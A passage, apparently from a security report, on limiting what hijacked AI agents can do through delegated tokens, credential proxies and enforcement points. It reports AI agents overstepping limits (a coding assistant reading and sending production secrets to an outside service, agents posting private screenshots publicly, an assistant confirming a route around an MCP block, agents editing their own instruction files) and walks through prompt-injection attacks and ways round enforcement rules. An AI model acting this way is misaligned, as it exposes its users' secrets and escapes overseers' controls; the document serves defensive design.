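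Suppose the bank server has a secret key *K* and issues the orchestrator a macaroon with a $5,000 limit. The orchestrator then adds three caveats for the payment agent. Each signature serves as the key for the next one:

- *s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, identifier)
- *s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, "amount at most $5,000")
- *s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, "invoice 1042 only")
- *s*₃ = HMAC(*s*₂, "amount at most $500")
- *s*₄ = HMAC(*s*₃, "expires at 10:05")

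The orchestrator received *s*₁ from the bank server and computed the rest. It sends the payment agent the identifier, the four caveats and *s*₄, but none of the earlier signatures. When the payment agent presents the macaroon, the bank server starts from *K*, recomputes the chain and compares the result with *s*₄. It then checks that the request satisfies every caveat.

If an attacker who controls the payment agent deletes "amount at most $500", the server computes HMAC(*s*₂, "expires at 10:05"), which does not match *s*₄. The attacker would need *s*₂ to produce a matching signature, but the payment agent never had it. The attacker can add a caveat such as "amount at most $10,000", but the $500 limit still applies.

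This protection fails if the attacker obtains an earlier version of the macaroon. Anyone who obtains the orchestrator's copy, with *s*₁, can use it for amounts up to $5,000 or add whatever caveats they like. A basic macaroon is also a bearer token, so a thief who copies the payment agent's version can use it until 10:05. A caveat that names the payment agent's key can prevent that if the bank server also requires proof that the sender holds the key.

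### Biscuit

A service that verifies macaroons needs the key *K*, which also lets it create new ones. This is acceptable when the bank server issues and checks its own tokens, but risky when many services share the key. Biscuit, a newer format, uses public-key signatures instead. The issuer signs the token's first block, which also contains a public key for the next block. The matching private key travels with the token.

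To add a restriction, the orchestrator writes a new block containing a fresh public key and signs the block with the private key it received. It passes on the token with only the matching fresh private key. The payment agent can add further blocks, but it cannot remove the orchestrator's, because the shortened token would need the private key that the orchestrator kept. Any service with the issuer's public key can verify the whole token without being able to create one.

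| | Token exchange | Macaroon | Biscuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who narrows the authority | The authorization server | Whoever holds the token | Whoever holds the token |
| What prevents widening | The server's own rules | The chain of HMAC signatures | The chain of public-key signatures |
| Contact with a server at each hand-over | Required | Not needed | Not needed |
| What a service needs to verify the token | The server's public key, or a query to the server | The secret key | The issuer's public key |
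| Record of each hand-over | In the server's log, and in the token if it lists actors | Only if the holder adds one | In the added blocks, though these need not name the agent |

Token exchange suits the expense company better because its agents already get their tokens from the login service, and the server can refuse a handover that breaks company rules. Macaroons and Biscuit are more attractive when agents delegate very often or can't always reach the server. A company can also combine the approaches by having a server add the restrictions and issue each new token, as Dantuluri and Sundi did in their experiment.

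### Testing the payment token

Suppose an attacker has taken over the payment agent's model while the agent holds the five-minute token for invoice 1042. The attacker first orders a transfer of $4,900 to their own account. The bank server refuses because the amount exceeds the $500 limit. With the orchestrator's token, the transfer would have gone through.

The attacker then orders a $480 payment to the same account and labels it "invoice 1042". The amount is below the limit, the invoice number matches and the token has not expired, so the bank server pays. The smaller token has reduced the loss by about 90%, but the attacker still receives $480. To prevent this transfer, the token must also specify the payee.

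| Request | Orchestrator's token | Token with invoice and $500 limit | Token that also fixes the payee |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4,900 to the attacker | Paid | Refused | Refused |
| $480 to the attacker | Paid | Paid | Refused |
| $480 to the software firm | Paid | Paid | Paid |

The login service should fill in the payee's account number from the supplier register, since a number that an agent supplies may come from a hostile email.

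The limit must also apply to the total of all transfers made with a token. If the bank server checks each transfer separately and accepts one a second, an attacker with the token that lacks a fixed payee could make 300 payments of $480 in five minutes, a total of $144,000. If the payee were fixed, the money would go to the software firm, which might return it, but the company would still have lost control of its account. The bank server therefore has to record that someone has used the token or paid invoice 1042. Neither token exchange nor a caveat can do this alone, because using the token does not change it.

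### What agent frameworks provide

In August 2026, Dantuluri and Sundi examined whether three popular frameworks and the MCP authorization rules by default limit what a hijacked agent can do. They checked each against eight requirements: traceable delegation, narrower authority at every hand-over, sender binding, short credential lifetimes, key rotation, revocation, audit records, and enforcement outside the model.

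| Framework or standard | Method | Requirements met by default |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.10 | Ran a real program, with a script in place of the model | None |
| CrewAI 1.15.13 | Inspected the code that runs tools | None |
| AutoGen 0.7.5 | Inspected the code that runs tools | None |
| MCP, July 2026 revision | Read the authorization specification | Some, mostly in part |

LangGraph executed the scripted agent's calls to tools outside its task. CrewAI and AutoGen had no built-in component to stop such calls. None of the three is presented as an authorization system, so developers are supposed to add these controls themselves. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a separate audit, which also found that LangChain, LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit did not check the values in each call by default.

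MCP does better because it ties each token to one server, which prevents reuse at another, but it has no mechanism for narrowing authority from one agent to the next. The study's rating of MCP is otherwise hard to use because its two tables disagree on three of the eight requirements. In the table of frameworks, MCP gets partial credit for key rotation and revocation and none for audit records. In the table of standards, it gets partial credit for audit records and none for the other two. MCP gets full credit for short-lived tokens in both tables, although it only recommends them.

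Dantuluri and Sundi then built a broker, a policy enforcement point that issues a narrower token at each hand-over and checks every tool call. The broker is about 160 lines of Python and signs tokens in the style of macaroons. Only the agent that receives a token can use it or delegate it further. The broker blocked all four kinds of attack in the study's threat model, while a system built to imitate common framework practice blocked none.

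The broker also resisted 11 attacks on its own design. These included removing a restriction, loosening one, moving a stolen token to another agent and using the child of a revoked token. It accepted none of 200,000 random or altered tokens. Random guessing would almost never produce a valid signature, so this test is better evidence that the checking code works than that the signatures are strong.

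In 2,000 randomly generated scenarios with 8,100 possible actions, a compromised sub-agent could reach an average of 1.5 actions through the broker, compared with all 8,100 using a shared bearer token. The 1.5 is the average size of the tasks the researchers delegated, so larger tasks would produce a larger number. More usefully, adding tools to the system did not increase what the compromised agent could reach.

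All of these tests ran in a synthetic environment with abstract actions and no live model. The researchers, who work for a vendor, designed both the broker and the attacks, and they have not released the code. The broker took about 2.6 microseconds per decision on a laptop, but running it as a separate service would add network delay.

The broker also depends on workload identity. In another test, an attacker who could present the victim agent's identity successfully used a stolen token. Dantuluri and Sundi report this dependence as an assumption of the design.

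### Misuse within the granted authority

The broker only compares each call with the restrictions in the agent's token, so it does not stop an agent from misusing authority that the token grants. Dantuluri and Sundi report that the broker blocks confused-deputy attacks, but it can block only those in which the agent's action falls outside the restrictions. Under the token that did not fix the payee, it would have allowed a $480 payment to the attacker.

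More precise tokens shrink this gap. PAuth, another 2026 system that Dantuluri and Sundi discuss, derives permissions from the user's request. A server can then check whether a value such as an account number came from a legitimate step or from injected text, though someone still has to decide which steps are legitimate.

A hijacked orchestrator poses a bigger problem, because it can request tokens. It could request ten $500 tokens for ten invented invoices, each within its $5,000 limit. The login service should compare each request with the list of approved invoices and keep a daily total. Some harmful results also come from combinations of individually permitted actions, so the system needs checks across several calls.

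### Linking an agent to its user

With narrow tokens alone, the bank server still can't determine whose authority the agent is using. Tobin South and colleagues argued in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (January 2025) that a service should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, which person the agent represents, and what that person allowed. If the agent logs in as its user, the service can't verify any of this, and nobody can later establish whether the person or the agent took an action.

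Their proposal extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, which many websites use for logins. One token identifies the user, a second describes the agent, and a third records that this user delegated certain permissions to this agent. They also proposed translating plain-language instructions into access rules that software can enforce and people can audit. For the clerk, "pay routine software bills" might become a list of suppliers and a limit of $500. A language model could draft such rules, but the clerk would have to review them, because a mistranslation would give the agent the wrong permissions.

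The proposal's main strength is that it builds on login systems companies already run. It does not prove that the agent will follow the user's intentions, and services benefit only if they read the new tokens. The user also gives up some privacy, since every service learns which person the agent acts for.

The draft *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Senarath and Dissanayaka, 2025) describes a similar link in more technical detail. When the application sends the user to the login page, it names the agent in a field called `requested_actor`. If the user agrees, the login service issues a code tied to the user, the application and that agent. To exchange the code for a token, the application must also supply the agent's own actor token. The resulting token names all three parties.

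This prevents one agent from using consent that the clerk gave to another. However, the draft makes the login service's consent page optional, so a service could comply with the draft without asking the clerk anything new. The draft expired in February 2026.

### Current IETF drafts on agents

The draft by Kasselman and colleagues is further along at the IETF, whose working group on workload identity adopted it. A working-group version replaced it in September 2026. The draft combines existing standards and proposes no new protocol. The access token names the agent as the client and the user as the subject, and a service has to consider both. A confirmation inside the agent's own interface does not count as authorization because the bank server cannot verify it, so the login service has to turn the user's approval into a token.

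Kasselman and colleagues also recommend transaction tokens for requests that pass through several programs inside one service. A transaction token records who started a transaction and its key details, such as the amount. An attacker who finds one in a log cannot use it with a larger amount or in another transaction. A May draft by Raut (2026), *Transaction Tokens For Agents*, would add the agent's identity and operating limits to such tokens.

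Another early draft deals with payments that need a person's approval. DeCock (2026), in *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL*, describes it for Duende, a company that sells identity software. Suppose the payment agent legitimately needs to pay a $4,900 bill:

1. The bank server refuses the request and returns a signed description of the payment and the reason it needs approval.
2. The agent passes the description on unchanged, and the client application presents it to the login service.
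3. The login service asks the right person, who may be someone other than the clerk.
4. After approval, the login service issues a token for that exact payment, and the agent tries again.

The agent cannot show the approver one payment and make another, because the bank server signed the description and checks the new token against it. The approver can still make a mistake, for instance by approving a false account number that looks plausible.

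A2A provides only part of what this process needs. *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control*, a post by the agent identity software project AGNTCY, explains that an A2A agent can pause a task to ask for authorization. If the task came from another agent, that agent can pause too, and so on until the request reaches a person. But A2A does not define what the approval covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it.

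An A2A message also has no field that names the requested operation. The receiving agent infers the operation from the text, so a policy enforcement point between two agents has no reliable value to check. AGNTCY suggests an extension in which the sender declares the operation. The receiver should use this declaration only to further limit the sender's authority, because otherwise a hostile sender could claim authority it does not have.

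Many of these proposals overlap. The IETF's *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), for example, proposes a dedicated delegation server to supply details that Kasselman and colleagues leave to OAuth. DeCock cites a count of more than 70 individual drafts before the IETF's OAuth group alone. Anyone can submit a draft, and most never become standards. A company that needs delegation now can build on token exchange, which has been a standard since 2020, and keep its own rules separate so that it can adopt a common format later.

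### Revoking authority down a chain

If the security team notices the orchestrator acting strangely and revokes its token, the payment agent's token may keep working. Under RFC 8693, exchanging one token for another does not create a lasting link between them, and whether revoking the old token also revokes the new one depends on the implementation.

Short lifetimes help only if the login service also limits renewals. If the service checks only signatures and expiry times, the orchestrator can take a ten-minute token it received just before 10:00 and exchange it at 10:09 for one that lasts until 10:19. A sub-agent can exchange that token at 10:18, and another can exchange the next at 10:27. The last token expires at 10:37, more than half an hour after the security team acted. If no token may outlive the one it came from, all of them expire by 10:10. The login service should also refuse to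 exchange a revoked token, which would block the first renewal at 10:09.

To stop the tokens immediately, the login service has to record which token came from which, and the bank server has to check that record on every call. Dantuluri and Sundi's broker does this easily because every call passes through it.

With macaroons, the issuer may not know which narrower versions exist, since agents create them without contacting it. All versions share the original identifier, so the bank server can reject them all by refusing that identifier, but this would also stop sub-agents that have done nothing wrong. The server can reject only the payment agent's version only if the orchestrator added a caveat containing a number unique to that hand-over. Biscuit gives each block in a token its own revocation identifier, so a service can reject one version and every version derived from it.

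Checking a central record on every call makes services depend on that record being available. Trujillo requires services to refuse a request whenever they cannot reach the revocation record. This is safe for payments, but an attacker who disrupts the server holding the record can halt every agent in the company. A less strict service could accept recent tokens for small payments during an outage and refuse large payments.

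Services can also receive notices of events such as a cancelled session or a changed credential, using a standard format called the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP). When the bank server receives a notice, it can drop the affected tokens before they expire. Kasselman and colleagues also require recipients to stop using cached decisions, because a stored approval might otherwise continue to allow calls. None of these methods reverses a transfer that the bank has already made.

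### Chains that cross organizations

Before paying invoice 1042, the payment agent might ask the software firm's billing agent whether the invoice is still open. The firm has its own authorization server, which does not accept tokens from the expense company's login service. A standard called identity chaining connects the two systems. The IETF (2026) took final comments on the standard until 11 May, and DeCock reports that the IETF's steering group has since approved it.

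The payment agent first trades its token at the company's login service for a short-lived signed grant addressed to the firm's authorization server. It then presents the grant to that server and receives a token for the billing agent. *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining* (Schwenkschuster, 2026) explains that if the firm's agent has to consult a third company, the same exchange is repeated between the firm and that company.

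Each organization keeps control of its own services. The software firm can limit grants from the expense company to questions about that company's invoices. It should set this limit itself, because an attacker who took over the expense company's login service could issue a grant in any employee's name.

The grant should also reveal as little as possible. The company's internal token may contain the names of its agents, the clerk's identity and the steps the request went through. DeCock describes a related proposal in which the company's login service removes such details before it issues the grant. Removing them conflicts with the wish for a complete delegation chain. If the firm sees only that the request came from "an authorized agent of the expense company", it cannot investigate a problem on its own, and the two companies need a shared reference number to match their records.

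Organizations also need to agree on what the fields mean. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, notes that existing specifications describe actors inconsistently across token types, and proposes a common form. Macaroons have a more basic problem, because the software firm would need the expense company's secret key to verify one. The firm could verify a Biscuit token with only a public key, but it would still have to interpret the restrictions correctly.

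Revocation is slower when access crosses from one company to another. The expense company can cancel its own tokens and refuse to issue new grants, but it cannot cancel a token that the software firm's server has already issued. It has to notify the firm or wait for the token to expire. The firm can withdraw access at any time, and Trujillo's draft explicitly gives this right to the organization that granted the access. The two companies should therefore agree on a maximum token lifetime and an emergency contact before their agents start to work together.

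## Keeping keys and permission checks outside the model

An agent's token must be stored somewhere while the agent works, and some services accept only a long-lived API key. Suppose the expense company's bank is one of these services. The payment agent must be able to use the bank key, but the key never needs to appear in its model's context. The company must also choose whether to put its payment rules in the model's instructions or in code that the model cannot change.

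### When a key counts as known to the model

Developers commonly put a key in the system prompt, a configuration file or an environment variable (a named value that a program receives when it starts). A key in the system prompt is in the model's context from the beginning. A key in either of the other two places can also end up there, because an agent that can run commands can open the file or print its environment variables. The program around the model then adds the output to the context like any other tool result.

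Under the untrusted-model assumption, an attacker chooses those commands. An assessor should therefore treat every key that the agent's process can read as exposed to the model, even if the key has never appeared in a prompt. Encrypting the file doesn't help if the agent's program can decrypt it. Moving the key to a local MCP server may not help either, because on Linux a program can usually read the environment variables of another program running under the same user account. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*, guidance from a software security foundation, similarly says that an attacker who takes over a coding agent with full developer permissions can do as much damage as one who takes over the developer's workstation.

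Once a key is in the model's context, it can spread even without an attack. The program sends it to the model's provider with later prompts, and the model may copy it into a message, a file or a command. The trace may record it too.

### How keys escape in ordinary work

TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes two cases that NordLayer, a security vendor, found with its monitoring product. In the first, an engineer asked a coding assistant to review proposed software changes. The task required only a GitLab access token, and the project's instructions directed the assistant to a configuration file that held it alongside production passwords and a token for a personnel system. The assistant read the whole file in ten sessions over three weeks and sent its contents to an outside AI service each time. When a fresh copy of the project lacked the file, the assistant retrieved all the computer's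 environment variables, which exposed more passwords. The assistant then described the leak in its output and recommended replacing the credentials.

Agent products can also write keys into their own files. Claude Code asks the user before it runs most commands. If the user picks "Yes, and don't ask again", it saves a rule in a settings file in the project folder. If the rule contains the exact command, it also contains any password typed in that command. GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* shows an example where an approved web request includes an access token. Claude Code tells Git, the version control program, to ignore the file, but it saves that instruction in the developer's personal Git settings. The instruction isn't copied with the project, so someone working on another computer can publish the file by accident.

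Apiiro, another security vendor, searched GitHub for public copies of this file in early November 2026. It found 104,185 copies, 1,122 of which held at least one real secret, according to iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets*. The widely reported total of 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories also includes secrets from older versions of the file, settings files that teams share on purpose and saved chat transcripts. Most of the exposed files belonged to individual developers, but 63 organizations were also affected.

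GitGuardian, which sells secret detection, counted everything uploaded in these settings files since January 2025, including files that people later removed. Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026) reports that GitGuardian's total was more than ten times as high.

| Who counted | Where the secrets were | Distinct secrets | Known to work |
|---|---|---|---|
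| Apiiro | Current public copies of the settings file | 1,379 | Not tested |
| Apiiro | The same, plus older versions, shared settings and transcripts | 2,539 | Not tested |
| GitGuardian | Claude Code settings, January 2025 to 7 November 2026 | 31,088 | 5,343 when found |
| GitGuardian | MCP configuration files on public GitHub | 24,008 | 2,117 |

The leak from Claude Code's settings had already shrunk before Apiiro published. GitGuardian's monthly count peaked at 12,535 in April 2026 and fell to 959 in October, and the company does not know why. GitGuardian and Apiiro disagree with Anthropic about what caused the leak. Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code, argued that people must have created the exposed files by hand, because Claude Code excludes the file from Git when it creates one. Infobae reports that GitGuardian checked about 3,000 occurrences and found every secret in a rule with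 exactly the format that the permission prompt produces. Apiiro reproduced the behaviour with Anthropic's current models and attributed it to Claude Code's software.

Scanning for secrets before publication catches only some of these leaks. Of the 1,122 files, the scanner gitleaks flagged 564 and TruffleHog flagged 643, while 215 were missed by both. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* explains that scanners look for known formats, such as a provider's prefix followed by a long random string. They can miss a database password typed into a command, because it can be an ordinary word.

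These files are a small part of a larger problem. Help Net Security's *29 million leaked secrets in 2025* reports that GitGuardian found 28,649,024 new secrets in that year's public GitHub commits (saved sets of changes), 34% more than in 2024. In its own release, GitGuardian (2026) reports that public commits grew by 43%, so leaked secrets per commit fell by about 6%. Commits made with Claude Code leaked secrets at a rate of about 3.2%, twice the GitHub average. GitGuardian cautions that this may also reflect human mistakes, because people with little security training now write more code and can ignore an assistant's warnings.

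Attackers can find such keys within minutes. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026) recounts an intrusion that Microsoft disclosed in November. An attacker's agent searched public GitHub, found a leaked application secret and signed in to a company's cloud account. Five minutes after starting the search, it was copying data from the service where the company stored its other keys. Few companies can replace a key that fast, and many never do. GitGuardian found that 64% of the secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked in 2026.

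### Adding the key after the request leaves the agent

A credential proxy is a separate program that holds the key and adds it to the agent's outgoing requests. In the expense system, the payment of €1,840 could run as follows:

1. The payment agent's software sends the transfer order to the proxy. The order carries the agent's certificate but no bank key.
2. The proxy verifies the certificate and looks up what the payment agent may do.
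3. It compares the destination, the type of request and the details with its rules. The request must go to the bank's address and create a transfer, and the amount and account number must match an approved invoice and the supplier register.
4. If everything matches, the proxy fetches the bank key from a vault (a service that stores secrets), adds it to the request and sends the request over a connection it has opened itself.
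5. It removes any copy of the key from the bank's answer and returns the rest to the agent.

The proxy has to check the destination before it adds the key. Otherwise a hijacked agent could give the attacker's address in place of the bank's, and the proxy would send the key there. Check Point Research found a similar flaw in Claude Code, since patched, in which a project file could make it send the user's API key to another server. The proxy should also not follow a redirect with the key attached, because the new address has not been checked.

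A gateway keeps a key secret only if it never passes the key to the agent or its model. *Credential Leakage Risks in MCP Gateways*, a post by the vendor hoop.dev, describes gateways that forward a user's raw token to the agent, which can then write the token into the code it generates.

The agent's machine should be able to reach the bank only through the proxy. If the bank allows it, each agent should have its own key, for the same reasons that agents should not share a token. If a service supports OAuth, the proxy can request and hold short-lived tokens in the same way, along with the private key that binds them to their holder.

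### What a hijacked agent can do through the proxy

A hijacked agent cannot read a key that only the proxy holds, so an attacker cannot steal the key and use it from another computer. But the agent can still send the proxy any request its rules permit. For example, if the proxy checks only that a request goes to the bank, the attacker can empty the account without learning the key.

The automation platform n8n encrypts its users' keys and applies them when a workflow runs, so anyone with sufficient access to an account can create a workflow that uses them. In *Leaked n8n API Tokens Exposed Live Instances to Credential Theft* (2026), The Hacker News reports that GitGuardian tested n8n access tokens from public GitHub commits. Of the 896 installations it could reach, 321 accepted at least one leaked token. With such access to its own test installation, GitGuardian could use stored credentials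 and, in some configurations, extract them. A proxy should therefore strongly authenticate its callers and offer no function that displays a key.

An attacker can also send data to a destination the proxy permits. If a coding agent is allowed to write to GitHub, a rule that checks only for GitHub's address does not stop the agent from publishing a confidential file in a public repository. The rule also has to specify which repository the agent can write to.

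A proxy controls only the requests that pass through it. In NordLayer's second case, an employee wanted an AI assistant to retrieve pages from Confluence, the company's documentation system, but the company's MCP connection appeared to block access. The employee asked whether a new API token would provide another route, and the assistant confirmed that it would. The block covered the MCP connection but not direct access with a token. The company could stop employees from creating such tokens or block direct connections from the assistant's machine. If employees have a legitimate need for the pages, it should also give them an approved way to retrieve the pages, or they will look for another way around the block.

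### Policy enforcement points

The proxy is one kind of policy enforcement point. Larger systems often divide the work between a decision point, which compares a request with the rules, and an enforcement point, which carries out the decision. For agents, the enforcement point is usually a gateway between the agents and their tools. If the gateway refuses a call, the call never reaches the bank, whatever text the model produces.

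A line in the system prompt such as "always ask before deleting" does not enforce a permission check. A hostile email can override it, and a model may ignore it even without an attacker. Vakaris Noreika of NordLayer told TechRadar that agents sometimes do things they were specifically instructed not to do. LeadDev's *Frontier AI models haemorrhage sensitive data* (2026) describes a study in which leading models inappropriately disclosed company data in up to 51% of cases, and advises building the controls around the model. If the company wants a person to approve deletions, the gateway has to hold each one until that person approves it.

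An enforcement point works only if every call passes through it, it refuses calls when it cannot reach its rules, and the agent cannot edit those rules. Coding agents often fail the last condition because their instructions and settings sit in the project folder, where the agents have write access. OWASP warns that an agent can change its own instruction files and so steer its later sessions.

### Narrowing a scope at each hand-over

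An ordinary enforcement point checks each call separately. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proposes one whose decisions also depend on what has already happened in the session and how authority passed from agent to agent. Muruaga, an independent researcher, published the design in August with its code and test data.

In the design, each agent has a scope *S* = (*R*, *A*, *D*, *X*). *R* is the set of resources the agent may use, *A* the types of action it may take and *D* the classes of data it may handle. *X* lists pairs of actions that must not occur in the same session. When an orchestrator delegates a task, the enforcement software combines the orchestrator's scope with the scope defined for the sub-agent's role:

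*S*₁ ⊓ *S*₂ = (*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂)

The sub-agent keeps only the resources, actions and data that both scopes permit, and it inherits the prohibitions of both. In the expense system, the result for the payment agent might look like this:

| Part | Orchestrator | Payment agent's role | Combined scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| *R* | Mailbox, supplier register, bank | Supplier register, bank, archive | Supplier register, bank |
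| *A* | Read, pay, edit supplier, send mail | Read, pay, edit supplier | Read, pay, edit supplier |
| *D* | Public, internal | Public, internal, confidential | Public, internal |
| *X* | Read with send mail | Edit supplier with pay | Both pairs |

The payment agent can no longer send mail, so the first pair has no effect on it. The second pair still prevents the agent from changing a supplier's account number and paying that supplier in the same session.

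The design also gives each session a damage budget. An administrator assigns every resource *r* a score, blast(*r*), between 0 and 1, based on how many people or systems it affects, how hard the damage is to reverse and how sensitive the data is. If agent *i* in the chain has the ceiling *bᵢ* and has used *uᵢ* of it, its blast radius is

BR(*i*) = {*r* in *Rᵢ* : blast(*r*) ≤ *bᵢ* − *uᵢ*}

By Muruaga's theorem, BR(*i*) is always a subset of BR(*i* − 1), so delegation never gives an agent access to a resource that its parent could not reach. This holds because the sub-agent's resources are a subset of its parent's. Its remaining budget also cannot exceed its parent's, because its ceiling is no higher and it starts with everything its parent has used already counted against it.

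Suppose an orchestrator with a ceiling of 0.90 may use a calendar entry, which Muruaga scores at 0.14, a shared team document (0.40) and a customer's personal record (0.72). By default, a sub-agent's ceiling is 70% of its parent's, here 0.63, so it cannot use the customer record. If the orchestrator uses the team document before delegating, it has 0.50 left and the sub-agent has 0.23, which is enough only for the calendar entry.

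The theorem assumes that software outside the agents narrows every scope, carries over the used budget and applies the same scores throughout the chain. It covers only a single chain, not the combined effect of several sub-agents. Three sub-agents with 0.23 each could together use 0.69, more than the orchestrator's remaining 0.50, unless the system keeps one running total for all of them. The theorem rules out only an increase in blast radius from one agent to the next, so the radius could stay the same. How much it shrinks depends on the roles and ceilings the administrator chooses.

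### Forbidden combinations of permitted actions

Some of the worst results come from combining actions that are harmless separately. An agent that is allowed to read confidential files and send external mail can leak the files, even though neither permission alone would let it.

Agents can expose private data by accident. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents inadvertently leak 13,000+ internal screenshots from 300 organizations* reports findings by the security firm Glow about agents that prepared software changes for review. Reviewers expected screenshots, but the agents' command-line tools could not attach images in private repositories, so the agents put the images in public repositories and linked to them. Taking a screenshot and writing to a repository were ordinary steps, but together they exposed unreleased products and financial data.

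Muruaga's enforcement point keeps a list of the action types used so far in the session, including those of earlier agents in the chain. If *X* contains the pair "read" and "send external mail", and the mail agent has read a file, the enforcement point then blocks every agent in that session from sending external mail. An attacker can try to avoid the rule by copying the file to an internal folder and sharing it through an internal message. For such cases, the design also supports ordered sequences of three or more actions, such as read, write, send internally.

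A second theorem states that no sequence of permitted actions can produce a prohibited outcome if *X* contains at least one pair of actions that the outcome requires. Once an agent has performed one action of the pair, the enforcement point refuses the other. The guarantee holds only if the administrator has thought of every prohibited outcome and *X* stays fixed during the session. The enforcement point must also check calls one at a time. If it checked two calls at the same time, both could pass because neither would yet be in the history.

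The rules on pairs also have an exception, which does not apply to the longer sequences. The task a user declares before the session starts can exempt a pair by explicitly permitting both actions. If the clerk's task is to read invoices and answer suppliers by email, "read" and "send external mail" may both be necessary. Once that pair is exempt, the theorem gives no protection against a leak through it. The company could define more specific action types, such as reading confidential files and reading invoices, and exempt only the pair that involves reading invoices.

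The history also ends with the session, so an attacker can get past the rule by making the agent read a file in one session and send it in a later one. Muruaga confirmed this in a test.

### Testing with the attack already inside

Most injection tests measure the model and its defences together, so a low success rate may only mean that the model ignored the attack. Muruaga excluded the model's resistance from the main security test. After the agent's first legitimate tool call, the test software inserted the attacker's call as though the model had chosen it, leaving the enforcement point to block it.

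The test used AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated office, banking, travel and Slack accounts, and covered 609 pairings of a user task with an attack. Muruaga also ran the rules without a live model on InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 prepared attack cases.

| Benchmark and attack | Success without the enforcement point | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, sending data or money out | 75–100%, depending on the domain | 0% |
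| AgentDojo, deleting files or removing users | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo, manipulation such as false calendar entries | 90.5% | 12.1% |
| InjecAgent, data theft | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, direct harm | 100% | 60.4% |

Some AgentDojo attacks failed even without a defence because the inserted call came before the agent had the data it needed.

The 0% result for data theft depends on a complete list of forbidden pairs. When Muruaga removed one pair from the InjecAgent rules, the success rate rose to 39.9%. In a third benchmark, the attacker could still use two tools that export data because the classifier had labelled them "write" instead of "send".

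The enforcement point also stopped some legitimate work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran 949 combinations of tasks and attacks with and without it. When the system refused every action that needed approval, the share of tasks completed fell by 13.9 percentage points. Banking had the largest drop, from 68.8% to 50.0%. The overall drop was 8.6 points when the test simulated a person approving actions that lacked only approval. On an idle laptop, 99% of call checks took at most 0.24 milliseconds, not counting network delay.

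These are good results for containment, but Muruaga wrote the rules for the same benchmarks used to test them and corrected faulty configurations before the final runs. The attack call always came at the same point and did not adapt to a refusal, whereas an attacker might spread the work over many turns or look for actions that the rules had misclassified. Muruaga designed 23 of these more deliberate attacks, and all turned out as expected from the design, including the one that succeeded across two sessions. No outside group has yet replicated the results, and no company has reported using the design in production.

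The approach does not depend on Muruaga's software. Muruaga ran the same AgentDojo test on Progent, an earlier system that enforces rules on individual tool calls. With handwritten rules, both systems blocked every attack and completed a similar share of tasks.

### Harm that remains within the rules

Eighteen of the 609 inserted attacks succeeded. In 12 the attacker created a calendar entry, and in two the attacker changed a scheduled payment. In these 14 cases the user's task required the same type of action, so the enforcement point could not distinguish the attacker's action from the user's. The other four attacks deleted files after reading them, and succeeded because *X* did not include the pair "read, then delete". Adding that pair would stop those four attacks, but might also break tasks in which a user wants to read a file and then delete it.

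More seriously, about 308 of the 510 direct-harm attacks in InjecAgent still worked, because each needed only one action that the agent was allowed to take. The design checks the type of action and the resource, and leaves the values in the call to other controls. It therefore treats the payment agent sending €1,840 to the fraudster's account the same as sending it to the paper supplier, since both are "pay" at "bank". The company still needs the proxy's check against the supplier register, or a token that fixes the payee.

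Such a comparison is difficult when the right value is a matter of judgement. Code can check an account number, but it cannot easily check whether a reply to a supplier concedes too much or a calendar entry is false. For those actions, the company has to rely on the model, accept the risk or ask a person.

### The work of writing policies

Someone has to write the rules and keep them up to date. Muruaga sets out the work in four steps: assign every tool to an action type, list the outcomes to prohibit, find the shortest sequence of actions that produces each one, and check that the rules block every sequence found. The lists were short in the tests. The simulated office had 32 tools, eight action types, seven forbidden pairs and eight forbidden sequences. The simulated bank had 13 tools, five forbidden pairs and three forbidden sequences.

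Short lists can still take a long time to get right, and Muruaga does not report how many hours the work took. The last step produces a coverage score, but a full score shows only that the rules block every listed outcome, and an outcome nobody thought of does not lower it. The work must also be repeated whenever a tool changes. For example, if an update to the mail server lets the "save draft" tool share drafts by link, the tool can now send data out and its old label is wrong.

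Software can write part of the policy. According to Muruaga, Progent's developers report that attacks succeeded in 1.0% of AgentDojo cases with automatically generated rules and in none with handwritten rules. A later version of Progent immediately applies automatic changes that narrow an agent's permissions, but asks for approval before widening them. This is sensible because wrongly widening permissions can let an attack through, while wrongly narrowing them interrupts work.

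The expense company can start with the few outcomes that would harm it most: a payment to an account outside the register, a changed account number, and invoices leaving the company. Muruaga suggests blocking forbidden combinations from the first day, but at first only logging actions that don't fit the declared task. The company can then see how much legitimate work it would have stopped by blocking those actions too.

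### Human approval and approval fatigue

Some actions are too damaging to leave to the rules alone. Muruaga's design gives each action an impact score

*I* = *w*₁ · irreversibility + *w*₂ · blast radius + *w*₃ · sensitivity

and requires approval above a threshold. Suppose the company chooses weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 and a threshold of 0.6. A large transfer rated 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5 scores 0.66 and needs approval. Reading an invoice, rated 0, 0.1 and 0.5, scores 0.14 and does not. The weights are a judgement, and small changes to them can move many actions across the threshold.

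When a person approves an action, the approval service issues a token that works once. Like the approval tokens DeCock describes, it covers only that exact action, identified by a hash of the action, its target and its details.

People stop reading approval requests carefully when they come too often. Claude Code's "don't ask again" option, meant to spare developers repeated prompts, produced the leaks that Apiiro counted. In ironPeak's first-hand account from February 2026, the prompts technically put a developer in control, but the developer approved commands after half-second glances and later found the saved secrets in a published settings file.

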